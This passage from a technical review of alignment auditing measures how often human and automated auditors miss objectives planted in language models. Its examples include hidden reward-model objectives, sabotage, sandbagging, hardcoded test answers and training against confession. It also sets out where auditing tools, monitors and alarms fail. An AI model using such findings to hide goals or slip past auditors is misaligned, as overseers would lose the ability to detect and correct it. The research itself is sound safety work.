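| The six models that failed the screen | Measured on all 13 | Measured on the 7 that passed | True miss rate for real plants |
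|---|---|---|---|
| All blanks | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Three blanks, three subtle | 57% | 30% | 45% |
| All subtle | 53% | 30% | 53% |

In the first row, the blanks double the measured miss rate, and removing them corrects it. In the last row, removing the six models makes the alarm look much better than it is, because those models are the hard cases. The measured rates in the second column are so close together that the experimenters can't tell from them which row is right.

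Screening is still worthwhile, but experimenters should report the miss rate both with and without the models that failed it. Better still, they could plot the miss rate against the strength of the behavior to show how well the alarm detects weakly planted objectives. They should also fix the screening criteria in advance, as Kane and colleagues did, because someone who has already seen the alarm's results could easily find a reason to exclude the models it missed.

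A planted behavior can also be strong and still hardly ever appear. One of the AuditBench behaviors shows up only when the user claims to be a researcher at Anthropic. If one conversation in a hundred contains a behavior's trigger, and the model shows the behavior in 60% of those conversations, there is a 55% chance that it won't appear at all in a hundred conversations. An alarm that doesn't go off on a recording of those hundred conversations has missed a real plant, because nothing in the recording reveals it. The experimenters should use trigger prompts to confirm that the behavior is present, but the miss rate they get will depend on whether they also run the alarm on those prompts.

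### Quirks that nobody planted

The opposite problem occurs when the model has quirks that the experimenters didn't plant. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the quirks Llama already had, so an auditor may correctly report one of these and be marked wrong.

Ordinary models have such quirks. Kane and colleagues worked with two that other researchers had found. Gemma3-27b-it expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it never ran. The second quirk didn't show up on Kane and colleagues' own test prompts, and it took a large automated search to find prompts that trigger it. So experimenters can't expect to list all of a model's quirks by chatting with it before they plant a new one.

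Planting an objective can also introduce unintended quirks. Marks and colleagues' model treated 2025 as the current year because many of the made-up documents were set then, and two of the teams auditing it spent time investigating this. In AuditBench, some models continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the audit transcripts they sampled, almost all from models trained with KTO. They traced it to a mistake in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were classifier errors.

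Unplanted quirks make the score too low for an auditor who has to name the planted behavior, but they make a misfit alarm's measured miss rate too low and its false-alarm rate too high. Suppose an alarm has a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and an unplanted quirk independently sets it off in 20% of runs. The measured miss rate falls to 24%, because runs in which only the quirk set off the alarm are counted as detections. The measured false-alarm rate rises to 24%, because the quirk also sets off the alarm when the planted behavior is on the list. If the experimenters then raise the threshold to bring false alarms back down to 5%, the alarm will miss more of the planted behaviors.

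Running the alarm on the original model helps identify quirks that existed before the planting. To catch quirks that come from the training itself, experimenters need a control model given similar training without the hidden behavior. Kane and colleagues made such controls for five smaller models of their own, using the same kinds of user prompts but only well-behaved answers.

When an auditor reports an unexpected behavior, someone also has to check whether it is real. After an automated reviewer flagged other unplanned behaviors in the AuditBench transcripts, Sheshadri and colleagues sampled about 17,000 new responses to see whether those behaviors recurred. Apart from the invented user messages, each appeared less than 1% of the time, so the team concluded they might be chance results. An auditor who reported one of them would be describing something a model did, though perhaps only once.

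## How often auditors identify a planted objective

Auditors who can only chat with a language model usually fail to identify the objective planted in it. Human teams did much better when they could search the model's training data, and automated auditors did better when they had a tool suited to how the objective was planted. The failure rates in this section measure how often auditors failed to name the objective, not how often a misfit check would fail to notice a missing goal. In most of these tests, the auditors already knew there was something to find.

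### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks and colleagues asked four teams of researchers to audit their model, whose objective is to score highly with reward models. The teams knew nothing about this objective. The organizers planned to let them look for anything concerning for about a day, then point out one odd behavior, a habit of ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself, and ask why the model did this and what else it did for the same reason. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to the 52 made-up errors of reward models and list more than 90% of them.

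| Team | Access | Result | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | model weights and training data | found the objective | 1.5 |
| 2 | model weights and training data | found the objective | 31 |
| 3 | training data, and weights it did not use | found the objective | 10 |
| 4 | conversations with the model only | failed | more than 70 |

One of the four teams failed, a rate of 25%, but with so few teams the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 81%, and all four were looking for the same objective. The difference in the teams' access is more informative than the average. The three successful teams were given the training texts, and all found the documents about reward-model errors, which made up one in 10,000 of those texts, and could then easily list the errors.

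The researcher who solved the game in 90 minutes found the documents using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. When the researcher entered a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviors, a feature for reward-model errors activated. Team 3 started the model's answers with the opening of a private note about what not to mention. The continuations repeatedly mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team keywords to search for, but the team had found the documents slightly earlier through a coincidence in the names of two fictional people.

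The fourth team had the access an outside auditor might get. It identified less than 15% of the behaviors and never found their cause. It could have succeeded without the training data, because Marks and colleagues confirmed that the model describes the Oxford study and lists all 52 errors when asked about it directly. The team came close at times, such as when it noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy 8.5 out of 10 on average.

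Marks and colleagues had the impression that the fourth team had too many hypotheses to search. In particular, the team couldn't rule out that the developers had simply trained the model to show each odd behavior. That explanation fits any collection of quirks, so if it is in the candidate set, it can keep a misfit alarm from going off, as the red gem did for the agent that started on the western edge of the board. Seeing the training data could have let the team rule it out, because the data did not contain examples of all the quirks.

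### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes three language-model agents that can repeat it as often as the experimenters like.

One of them is an investigator agent, a language model that tries to find out what another model has been trained to do by chatting with it, searching the training data and using interpretability tools. It solved Marks and colleagues' game in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the team ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% each would include at least one success 43% of the time, but somebody would still have to recognize which attempt was right. The team had used this game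 to develop the agent, so both success rates may be higher than they would be on a new objective.

A second agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and looks for problems of any kind. It found seven of ten planted behaviors, but three failures in ten would be compatible with a true failure rate from 7% to 65%. People still have to read the large number of possibly concerning conversations it returns.

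The third agent has an easier job because a researcher describes the behavior and the agent only has to write a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behavior from those without it, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors. The agents worked on different tasks, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that thinking of the right behavior is often harder than checking for it.

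But knowing what to look for isn't always enough. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models and asked which were sandbagging, meaning deliberately doing worse on tests than they could. The team classified one of the five correctly, and two when it tried again with permission to train the models. Taylor and colleagues warn that their game is too small to give detection rates.

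### Fifty-six models and ten guesses

AuditBench was meant to solve the problem of small samples. The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

1. The instructions tell the investigator that the model has a planted quirk and ask it to find it.
2. The investigator chats with the model and uses any extra tool it has, until it has written about 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).
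3. It narrows its findings to at most ten guesses.
4. Another language model, which knows the planted behavior, judges whether any of the guesses captures it.

Sheshadri and colleagues did this 16 times for each of the 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 runs per set.

| Tools and models | Identified the behavior | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone, all models | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Chat and the best extra tool, all models | 58.0% | 42.0% |
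| Average over tools, easiest models | 51.3% | 48.7% |
| Average over tools, hardest models | 22.2% | 77.8% |

The models that were easiest to audit had learned their behavior from documents and had the milder training against confession, while the hardest had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training, KTO. On the hardest models, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

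With the best tool, the model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering as an assistant. A second language model writes 20 or 100 openings at a time, and the investigator reads all the continuations. This suits models that learned from documents, because they were trained to continue documents. On those models, the tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the milder training against confession and 82.6% with KTO. The four groups of models are equally large, so the tool's overall success rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on models that learned from conversations. Few models have a success rate near the overall average.

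Models may also be able to describe a behavior more easily if they learned it from documents. In a March 2026 post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that, before any training against confession, models that had learned from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models that had learned from conversations.

Allowing ten guesses makes the investigator look better at identifying behaviors than it is. A run succeeds if any guess is right, and wrong guesses are not penalized. The instructions encourage the investigator to use nearly all ten and to keep candidates it is less sure of. If each guess had only a 5% chance of being right, independently of the others, ten guesses would have a 40% chance of including a right one. If every run with chat alone used all ten guesses and each successful run had exactly one right guess, then only about one guess in 28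 was right, and an auditor who submitted such a list would raise far more false suspicions than true ones.

The judge partly limits this by rejecting vague guesses. But Prasanna and colleagues got some specific made-up goals from a model with no planted quirk, and a specific guess like these can be right by accident. An investigator with ten guesses has more chances of such a match. One way to measure the effect would be to run the same investigator on the original Llama model and grade its guesses against each of the 14 behaviors.

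Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may have slightly raised the success rates with those tools. But they think more work on the investigator would probably improve its results.

### How often a list of ten leaves out the right answer

Allowing ten guesses is a fair test for someone who needs a candidate set, because the investigator's final list is a candidate set, drawn up after studying the model. The failure rate is the share of these lists that leave out the planted behavior. With chat alone, it is 64.5%.

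This number affects how reassuring a silent alarm is. The gem-board calculation started from a 10% chance that the true goal was missing. If it starts from 64.5% instead, the chance is still 48% after the three-step alarm stays silent, and 30% after the one-step alarm does. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody knows the miss rates and false-alarm rates of comparable alarms for language models. But an analyst with such unreliable lists would need a very good alarm. If its false-alarm rate were 5%, its miss rate would have to be below 2.8% for silence to lower the chance of a missing behavior to 5%. Experimenters would have to test the alarm on 108 held-out goals without a miss to show that its miss rate is that low.

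The calculation also assumes that the alarm detects every missing behavior equally well. But the behaviors an investigator doesn't think of may be the ones that leave the least evidence, and an alarm that uses the same conversations would probably miss more of those.

### When preset scenarios don't cover the problem

One part of AuditBench comes close to giving an auditor an incomplete list. Petri is an auditing agent that turns short written scenarios into long conversations with a model. Sheshadri and colleagues ran its 106 preset scenarios three times on each model, for about 318 conversations each. A judge scored how concerning and how bizarre each conversation was. The investigator could read summaries of the 50 highest-scoring conversations and open the full conversations.

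Most of Petri's preset scenarios give the model an opportunity for high-stakes sabotage. They aren't meant to cover every possible problem, and they don't match AuditBench's planted behaviors well, since few of those relate to sabotage.

The selection of conversations has the same weakness as a posterior over an incomplete candidate set. The ranking always has a top 50, even if none of those conversations shows the planted behavior. But the summaries come with the judge's scores, so an investigator could in principle notice that even the top conversations are unremarkable.

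| Planted behavior | Identified with chat alone | Identified with Petri's summaries | Failure rate, chat alone | Failure rate, with Petri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 behaviors | 35.5% | 30.9% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| Withholds help that might harm animals ("Animal Welfare") | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs | 6% | 42% |
| Defers to users who are wrong ("Defer-To-Users") | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs | 73% | 36% |

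The investigator nearly always found the model's concern for animals by chatting with the model, but did worse when it had access to Petri's summaries. Runs that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as runs without Petri. Half of them used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which investigators without Petri almost never considered. This left less time to come across the model's concern for animals.

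The Defer-To-Users result goes the other way. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that Petri helps with behaviors that develop over several turns, which single questions only sometimes reveal. For example, a model may correct a user's mistake at first but give in when the user insists. So scenarios written to look for sabotage can produce evidence of other behaviors, as long as they put the model in varied enough situations. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy saw a similar benefit when they had the other player act at random.

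The overall drop of 4.6 percentage points is less informative than these two rows because it averages large changes in both directions over only 14 behaviors. A different choice of behaviors might have produced a gain.

This experiment also differs from a held-out goal test in two important ways. The investigator could guess anything instead of choosing from a list, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not compare the preset scenarios with a matching control set that covered the planted behaviors. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the harm came from poor coverage and how much from giving the investigator 50 summaries to read. They also don't report how often an investigator remarked that Petri seemed to be testing the wrong things. Such a remark would have been a flag in the sense used here, even if the investigator went on to guess wrong.

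### Why good evidence often doesn't lead to the right answer

Several tools turned up useful evidence but did not help the investigator much. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Investigators didn't use their tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it. Investigators with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviors that the automated version reliably brought out in models trained on documents. They also used tools badly. When they could write the beginning of the model's answer, they often chose words the model would probably have said anyway.

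An investigator can miss a planted behavior because it never tries an input that triggers it. Having a second model generate many inputs at once largely solves this problem for some behaviors. For example, the investigator rarely discovered by chatting that a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, because it had no reason to claim to be a researcher there. A tool that asks the model to write the user's side of the conversation produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated different users and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on one trained on conversations. Both models had the milder training against confession.

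Tools can also distract the investigator, as Petri's summaries did. Honesty steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to make it more honest, was worse. The steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and investigators followed these false leads. They succeeded 22.3% of the time, compared with 35.5% using chat alone.

The last reason is the most relevant to missing goals. Sheshadri and colleagues say that checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy, but coming up with the right hypothesis is hard. One model had learned to hardcode answers to impossible programming tasks so that its code passed the tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder showed active features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint. Investigators then asked general questions about puzzles and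 coding, but did not check whether the model was faking solutions.

Another model becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy and failed to identify the behavior.

It is unclear whether the peppy model would have set off a misfit alarm. If the candidate set contained only an ordinary model with no hidden behavior, the enthusiasm should have set off the alarm, even though the investigators misidentified it. But if the candidate set included sycophancy, that might have explained the enthusiasm well enough to keep the alarm silent. AuditBench's results don't show in how many of the failed runs the investigator noticed something real but described it wrongly.

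Some of the gap may also come from judging clues in hindsight. To measure how good a tool's evidence was, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model judge whether each output would help an auditor who didn't know the planted behavior, but the model had been told what it was. A mention of programming formats looks like an obvious clue to someone who has just read about hardcoded answers. Designers of a misfit alarm have the same advantage if they know which junctions to watch.

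An auditor can also lose evidence when it summarizes. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without training them to hide it. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with each of these models and with each of two harmless ones. The auditor almost always recognized the sabotage in its notes on single conversations, but its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. All five models behaved erratically at times, which probably obscured the sabotage in the averages. A human researcher who read the highest-scoring conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. As in the example with Gaussian and Cauchy data, the extremes were more informative than the average.

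### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Auditors can try to avoid having to think up hypotheses by looking at what training changed. If they have a copy of the model from before the training, they can use model diffing, which means comparing that copy with the trained model.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that the two versions give to every possible next token, before the model turns the scores into probabilities. For a token v after a piece of text x, the difference is

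Δ(v, x) = score after training − score before training

They compute this at many positions in ordinary web text unrelated to the planted objective. At each position, they record the tokens whose scores rose the most, then give the auditor the tokens recorded most often. A model trained on documents about baking cakes may raise the score of "cake" even in text about something else, although not enough for the word to appear in its answers.

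On models with planted biases, one pass of the method found tokens related to roughly a third of the biases. Someone still has to work out the bias from a related token, such as what the model does with cakes. To see whether the tokens help with that, Kocher and colleagues gave them to an auditing agent, GPT-5, that could also question both versions of the model. In some tests the agent had to describe the subject of the training, and a grader scored its descriptions from 1 to 5. The agent scored higher with the tokens than without them. It also scored higher than with an earlier comparison method, even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as text about the subject.

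Two other methods have been tried on AuditBench. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes one that takes the difference between the weights of the two versions and keeps only its strongest direction, on the theory that the planted behavior is concentrated there. This did substantially better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but stayed close to the baseline on models trained on conversations. The other method exaggerates the differences in token scores while the model writes, so that it produces words it would normally suppress. It performed about as well as the first, and it can also work without the earlier version by using a model with a safety prompt for comparison.

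These methods don't need a candidate set, but by themselves they don't show whether a goal is missing from one. They produce a result even for a model with nothing hidden in it, because every trained model has some tokens whose scores rose the most, and every difference in weights has a strongest direction. To use either result as a sign of a missing goal, an auditor would first need to know what the results look like for harmless training.

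## Tests in which the auditor may say that nothing on the list fits

In Prasanna and colleagues' audit, the auditor may conclude that a model has no quirk, and some of the models have none planted in them. The results can therefore be used to measure false alarms as well as misses.

### Blind auditors and clean models

The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was told that the model might have one planted quirk or none. It read between 1 and 50 of the model's answers to questions such as what makes the model different from other AI assistants.

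Prasanna and colleagues ran this test on 14 AuditBench models. Each had learned its quirk from documents and had received the milder training against confession. The models answered under three sets of instructions. For each model and sample size, Prasanna and colleagues drew 100 random samples of answers. The original Llama model, which has no planted quirk, served as a control.

| What the audited model was told | Planted quirk identified at least in part (3 answers) | Highest possible miss rate (3 answers) | False-alarm rate on the original Llama (50 answers) |
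|---|---|---|---|
| Only its name | 25% | 75% | 47% |
| It has a secret goal and should be open about it | 21% | 79% | 51% |
| It has a specific goal and must never deny it | 38% | 62% | 92% |

A miss here means that the auditor finds no quirk in a model that has one. The table gives only an upper limit on the miss rate, because the published failure rates don't separate misses from descriptions of the wrong quirk. The auditor does much better when it sees more answers. With 20 answers and the strictest instructions, it identified the quirk in 80% of cases, so it missed at most 20%. The false-alarm rates come from 50 answers, so the miss and false-alarm rates in each row aren't a matched pair.

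The false-alarm rates are so high that a reported quirk is weak evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a planted quirk. Under the strictest instructions, a reported quirk raises this to at most 10.8%, even if the auditor reports one in every model that has one. When the model is told only its name, a reported quirk raises it to at most 19%.

These rates also come from very few clean models. Each of the 100 selections uses one of four recorded answers to each of the same 50 questions, so the selections overlap heavily. They show how the auditor reacts to this Llama model, but little about how it would react to another.

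### Why clean models set off false alarms

A clean model has to make up a goal if it is told that it has one and must not deny it. The auditor was warned about this in its instructions, and told that invented goals tend to be generic and to change from one answer to the next, whereas a real quirk keeps coming back.

That rule fails if a clean model keeps inventing the same goal, as Llama often did with maximizing user engagement. Invented goals can also sound specific and alarming. One clean model, asked what it would admit if honesty had no consequences, claimed that its goal was to replicate itself and accumulate data.

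Pressure to name a goal isn't the whole explanation, because the auditor still reported a quirk in nearly half of the cases where Llama had been told only its name. The auditor was also told to be decisive and commit to the most likely hidden behavior even on weak evidence, which may have lowered its threshold for reporting a quirk.

Prasanna and colleagues also made quirks easier to identify by training the original Llama to imitate a quirked model's answers to ordinary chat questions. The imitator seems to pick up the quirk more readily than the habit of hiding it. Given three answers and the strictest instructions, the auditor identified the quirk in 78% of cases for the imitators, compared with 38% for the quirked models themselves. This probably overstates the benefit, since the researchers used their knowledge of the true quirk to choose which stage of each imitator's training to audit.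 Under the same instructions, the auditor also had a false-alarm rate of 82% when given 50 answers from an imitator of a clean model, so the method does not solve the problem of invented goals.

### "No quirk" and "a quirk not on my list"

An auditor with a list needs a way to say that the model's quirk is missing from it. Concluding that the model has no quirk is different, because "an ordinary model with no hidden behavior" is itself a candidate explanation, and an auditor who chooses it has found one that seems to fit.

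| Auditor's verdict | True quirk off the list | True quirk on the list |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary model | miss | no alarm, but the wrong explanation |
| A quirk on the list | miss, and the wrong quirk | no alarm, though possibly the wrong quirk |
| A quirk that is not on the list | correct alarm | false alarm |

Prasanna and colleagues' auditor had no list, so it could not answer that nothing on the list fit. But their recorded answers would allow a proper held-out test with little extra work. The auditor would get descriptions of 13 of the 14 quirks, leaving out the true one, and choose among the three verdicts. Repeating the test with all 14 descriptions would give the false-alarm rate.

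### Multiple-choice questions with the answer removed

Researchers have also tested whether language models reject an incomplete list by giving them multiple-choice questions with the correct answer removed. These tests don't involve goals, but their results matter for misfit alarms because language models now do much of the auditing.

Models tested in 2025 often failed to choose "None of the above" when it was correct. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), accuracy fell from about 63.2% to 28.5% when that option replaced the correct answer, a miss rate of about 71%. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) found that models could reason correctly and still not choose "None of the above" or "Something else". Instead, they repeatedly redid the calculation to try to reach one of the listed numbers. This happened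 in about 29% of Gemma's multiple-choice outputs and 14% of Llama's. These are shares of all multiple-choice outputs, so they would understate the miss rate if some questions did have their answer listed.

A model may also pick a wrong option because it can't answer the question. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, distinguished this from a failure to reject the list. They removed the correct option from each of 1,118 mathematics questions and told the models to abstain if no listed option was valid. Models lost one point for a wrong choice and nothing for abstaining. Kim and Jung then looked separately at the questions that each model had answered correctly every time when the right option was there.

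| Model | Accuracy with the answer listed | Chose a wrong option after removal | The same, on questions it had always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The last column is the most troubling for auditing. A model that could reliably find the answer still chose something else from the list in 9% to 46% of cases. This is like an observer who knows about the green gem answering "red".

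When Kim and Jung's instructions stated only the penalty, without mentioning that the list might contain no valid option, Gemini-3.0-Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it had always solved, compared with 9.1% when the instructions did mention it. Changing the size of the penalty barely affected the rates, which suggests the models weren't weighing the odds. A correct choice earned four points, so a model that weighed them should have gambled on any option with more than a 20% chance of being right, and a larger penalty should have discouraged some of these gambles.

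GPT-5-mini chose a wrong answer on 46.5% of 340 questions from many subjects, compared with 14.4% of questions in mathematics. Kim and Jung don't treat this as a controlled comparison, because the questions also differed in other ways, such as the number of options. They report no false-alarm rate in their main results, so a model that always abstained would look perfect.

### Both kinds of error in one test

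Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured both misses and false alarms. For reading-comprehension passages with five questions each, they combined all the options into one list of 20, then deleted the correct answers to two of the questions. The model had to assign an option to each question or answer "none". A miss is assigning an option to a question whose correct answer was deleted, and a false alarm is answering "none" to a question whose correct answer is still on the list.

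They also asked the same questions in the usual format, with a short list of options for each question that included "none of these."

| Model | Misses, combined list | False alarms, combined list | Misses, "none of these" printed | False alarms, "none of these" printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17% | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | 14% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 5% | 24% | 16% |
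| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 3% | 44% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 0% | 52% | 11% |

With the combined list, Qwen3-32B raised no false alarms, but only because it almost never answered "none". If an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the right answer is missing from the list, that estimate should fall only to 9.9% when Qwen3-32B doesn't answer "none", but to 2.3% when Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't.

Printing "nothing on the list fits" as an option reduced misses for all eleven models in the study. It also raised false alarms for ten of them, as a lower threshold for reporting a misfit would. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, both misses and false alarms fell. The lists were also shorter when the option was printed, so the option may not account for all of the improvement.

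A model's skill at picking the right answer did not reliably predict its skill at rejecting the list. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered almost exactly the same share of the answerable questions correctly, about 75%, but their miss rates were 28% and 70%. Miss rates also varied by subject. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 17% on reading comprehension to 38% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

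Eltahir and colleagues had the models answer with little or no reasoning beforehand, so the same models might do better if allowed to think first. But an audit is probably harder than these tests in one respect. In mathematics, a model can work out the answer and see that it isn't listed, whereas an auditor usually can't calculate a hidden goal and has to notice that every listed goal fits badly.

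### Activity that a panel of models cannot explain

Another approach looks for misfit inside the model instead of relying on an auditor's verdict. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) compares a new model's internal activity with that of four reference models, called the panel.

1. They run the panel on a large collection of web text and record each model's activity at a layer 60% of the way through.
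2. They train a shared dictionary of 65,536 features, only a few of which are active at once. A separate linear map for each model reconstructs its activity from these features.
3. For a new model, they keep the dictionary fixed and fit only a new linear map, using neutral text.
4. They subtract the reconstruction from the new model's real activity.
5. They train a second, smaller dictionary on what is left, to break it into features that people can interpret.

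In symbols, the leftover activity on a piece of text x is

r(x) = h(x) − D · z(x)

where h is the new model's activity, z is the set of shared features active when the panel reads the same text, and D is the fitted map. The panel plays a similar role to the candidate set, and r is a measure of absolute fit.

Wu and Che chose three objectives that were absent from the panel and planted each one in both Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The objectives were promoting a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Wu and Che then ranked the leftover features by how much more active each was in conversations that showed the objective than in matched conversations that didn't.

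A feature for the planted objective came first in all six cases. In the Mistral models, the first relevant feature ranked 12th on average with a dictionary trained on the model alone, and ninth with one trained jointly with a single other model. Removing the six highest-ranked leftover directions while the model was writing reduced the planted behavior from 100% to 0%, which is good evidence that they help produce it. Wu and Che warn that such interventions can also make answers generic.

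Six successes out of six would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 39%, or up to 63% if each of the three objectives counts as one case. The paper describes the six inconsistently, in some places as three objectives in two models and in others as three training runs in two model families.

The more serious limitation is that the ranking used prompts chosen to bring out the planted objective. An auditor who doesn't suspect a dessert brand has no reason to collect conversations about dessert. Choosing prompts this way gives the same advantage as knowing which four junctions to watch.

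An alarm based on leftover activity would need a threshold for how much is normal. Wu and Che found 2,939 active leftover features in unmodified Mistral and 6,723 in unmodified Qwen. Replacing Qwen's activity with the reconstruction disturbed its predictions about seven times as much when Qwen was outside the panel as when it was inside. Some of Qwen's leftover features concerned political topics such as emergency powers and media suspension. Suppressing them reduced the share of answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42% on the prompts tested. These features therefore reflected a real difference in behavior, though nobody had planted it. An alarm triggered by any leftover feature would go off for almost every new model.

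Wu and Che acknowledge that the method would miss a hidden goal shared by every model on the panel, because that goal would look normal. It might also miss a goal expressed through familiar content. If the panel models represent flattery when they read a flattering conversation, for example, the shared features could explain much of the new model's activity. The made-up dessert brand is a much easier case. A fairer test would use less distinctive objectives and prompts chosen without knowledge of those objectives, and would run the same procedure on models with harmless extra training.

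### Uncertainty about a language model's reward

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, apply Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to language models. They compare a baseline model's answers with those of a version trained to be less toxic, and infer what reward the training favored. The reward of an answer o is a weighted sum of fixed numerical features of the text, R(o) = θ · φ(o). The probability that the trained model's answer o⁺ has the higher reward, and so is preferred to the baseline's answer o⁻, is

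P(o⁺ preferred | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ · (φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻))))

where α is a fixed constant. The method produces a probability distribution over the weights θ, which makes it possible to ask how much the plausible reward functions disagree about an answer:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible, and one gives an answer a 95% chance of being preferred while the other gives it 5%. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each function's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. The disagreement is the difference, 0.71 bits. If both functions predict 50%, the disagreement is zero because the two predictions are identical. Bou and colleagues treat high disagreement as a sign that the inferred objective can't be trusted on that input.

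This signal mainly detects a lack of data. The variance of an answer's reward is φ(o)ᵀ Σ φ(o), where Σ is the remaining uncertainty about the weights. It depends on the text's features and on how precisely the data determine the weights, but it doesn't measure whether any set of weights explains the model's behavior. Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data. They present this as evidence that the method detects unfamiliar inputs. The correlation does support that, but it also suggests that the signal would add little on familiar inputs.

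On the gem board, for example, an observer without green on the list is almost certain after the steps north that the goal is red, so its uncertainty about the next move is close to zero just before the agent turns west.

In another test, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords and checked whether the variance could pick out the affected outputs. A randomly chosen output with a keyword had a higher variance than a randomly chosen clean one 86% to 88% of the time. The corresponding figure for a standard toxicity classifier's score was 55% to 58%, close to chance. If the variances formed two bell curves of equal width, an alarm that wrongly flagged 5% of clean outputs would still miss about half of the affected ones. The keywords also made the text unusual, which a missing objective need not do.

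Bou and colleagues suggest a second signal that sounds more relevant. They feed in the data over five rounds and track the spread of the distribution over weights. A shrinking spread means less ambiguity, and any expansion, they say, flags conflicting data or a misspecified reward. But their own model rules out an expansion. They approximate the distribution with a separate variance σⱼ² for each weight, and at the best fit

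1/σⱼ² after the round = 1/σⱼ² before + average of Σᵢ α² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢⱼ²

where pᵢ is the predicted probability that the trained model's answer in pair i is preferred, dᵢⱼ is the difference between the two answers on feature j, and the average is over the fitted distribution. Every added term is zero or positive, so the variance can only fall or stay the same, even if the new pairs contradict all the earlier ones. An expansion would mean that the fitting procedure had stopped too early. The steady shrinking they observed therefore can't show that the true objective is within the model's reach.

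Their last check comes closer to measuring misfit. They train the baseline model on the inferred reward and see how it behaves, which resembles a posterior predictive check because it tests what an agent with the inferred goal would do. Training on the reward inferred after one round produced broken fragments of text, while rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. But they judge success by comparing these runs with one that used the true reward, which an auditor of an unknown model wouldn't have. An auditor could instead compare the model trained on the inferred reward with the audited one.

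In all of these experiments, the features could represent the true objective reasonably well. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that weak features can hide the structure of a task. A held-out version would remove information about toxicity from the features to see whether any of the signals changed. A natural statistic to watch would be the share of pairs that the inferred reward predicts correctly, which was 75% for a model with one billion parameters and 77% for one with eight billion. Without such a test, nobody knows how far that share would fall if the objective were missing.

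## Whether the measured rates carry over to frontier models

An analyst auditing a frontier model can't directly check whether a miss rate measured on planted objectives applies to it, because nobody knows the model's goals in advance. But frontier models differ from test models in several known ways, and most of these differences suggest that an alarm would miss more often than it did in the test.

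### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Experimenters usually plant an objective by training a finished model on a narrow range of texts, which leaves marks inside the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models on 10,000 pieces of web text before and after such training. They compared the internal activity at a middle layer for each of the first five tokens and averaged the difference over all the texts:

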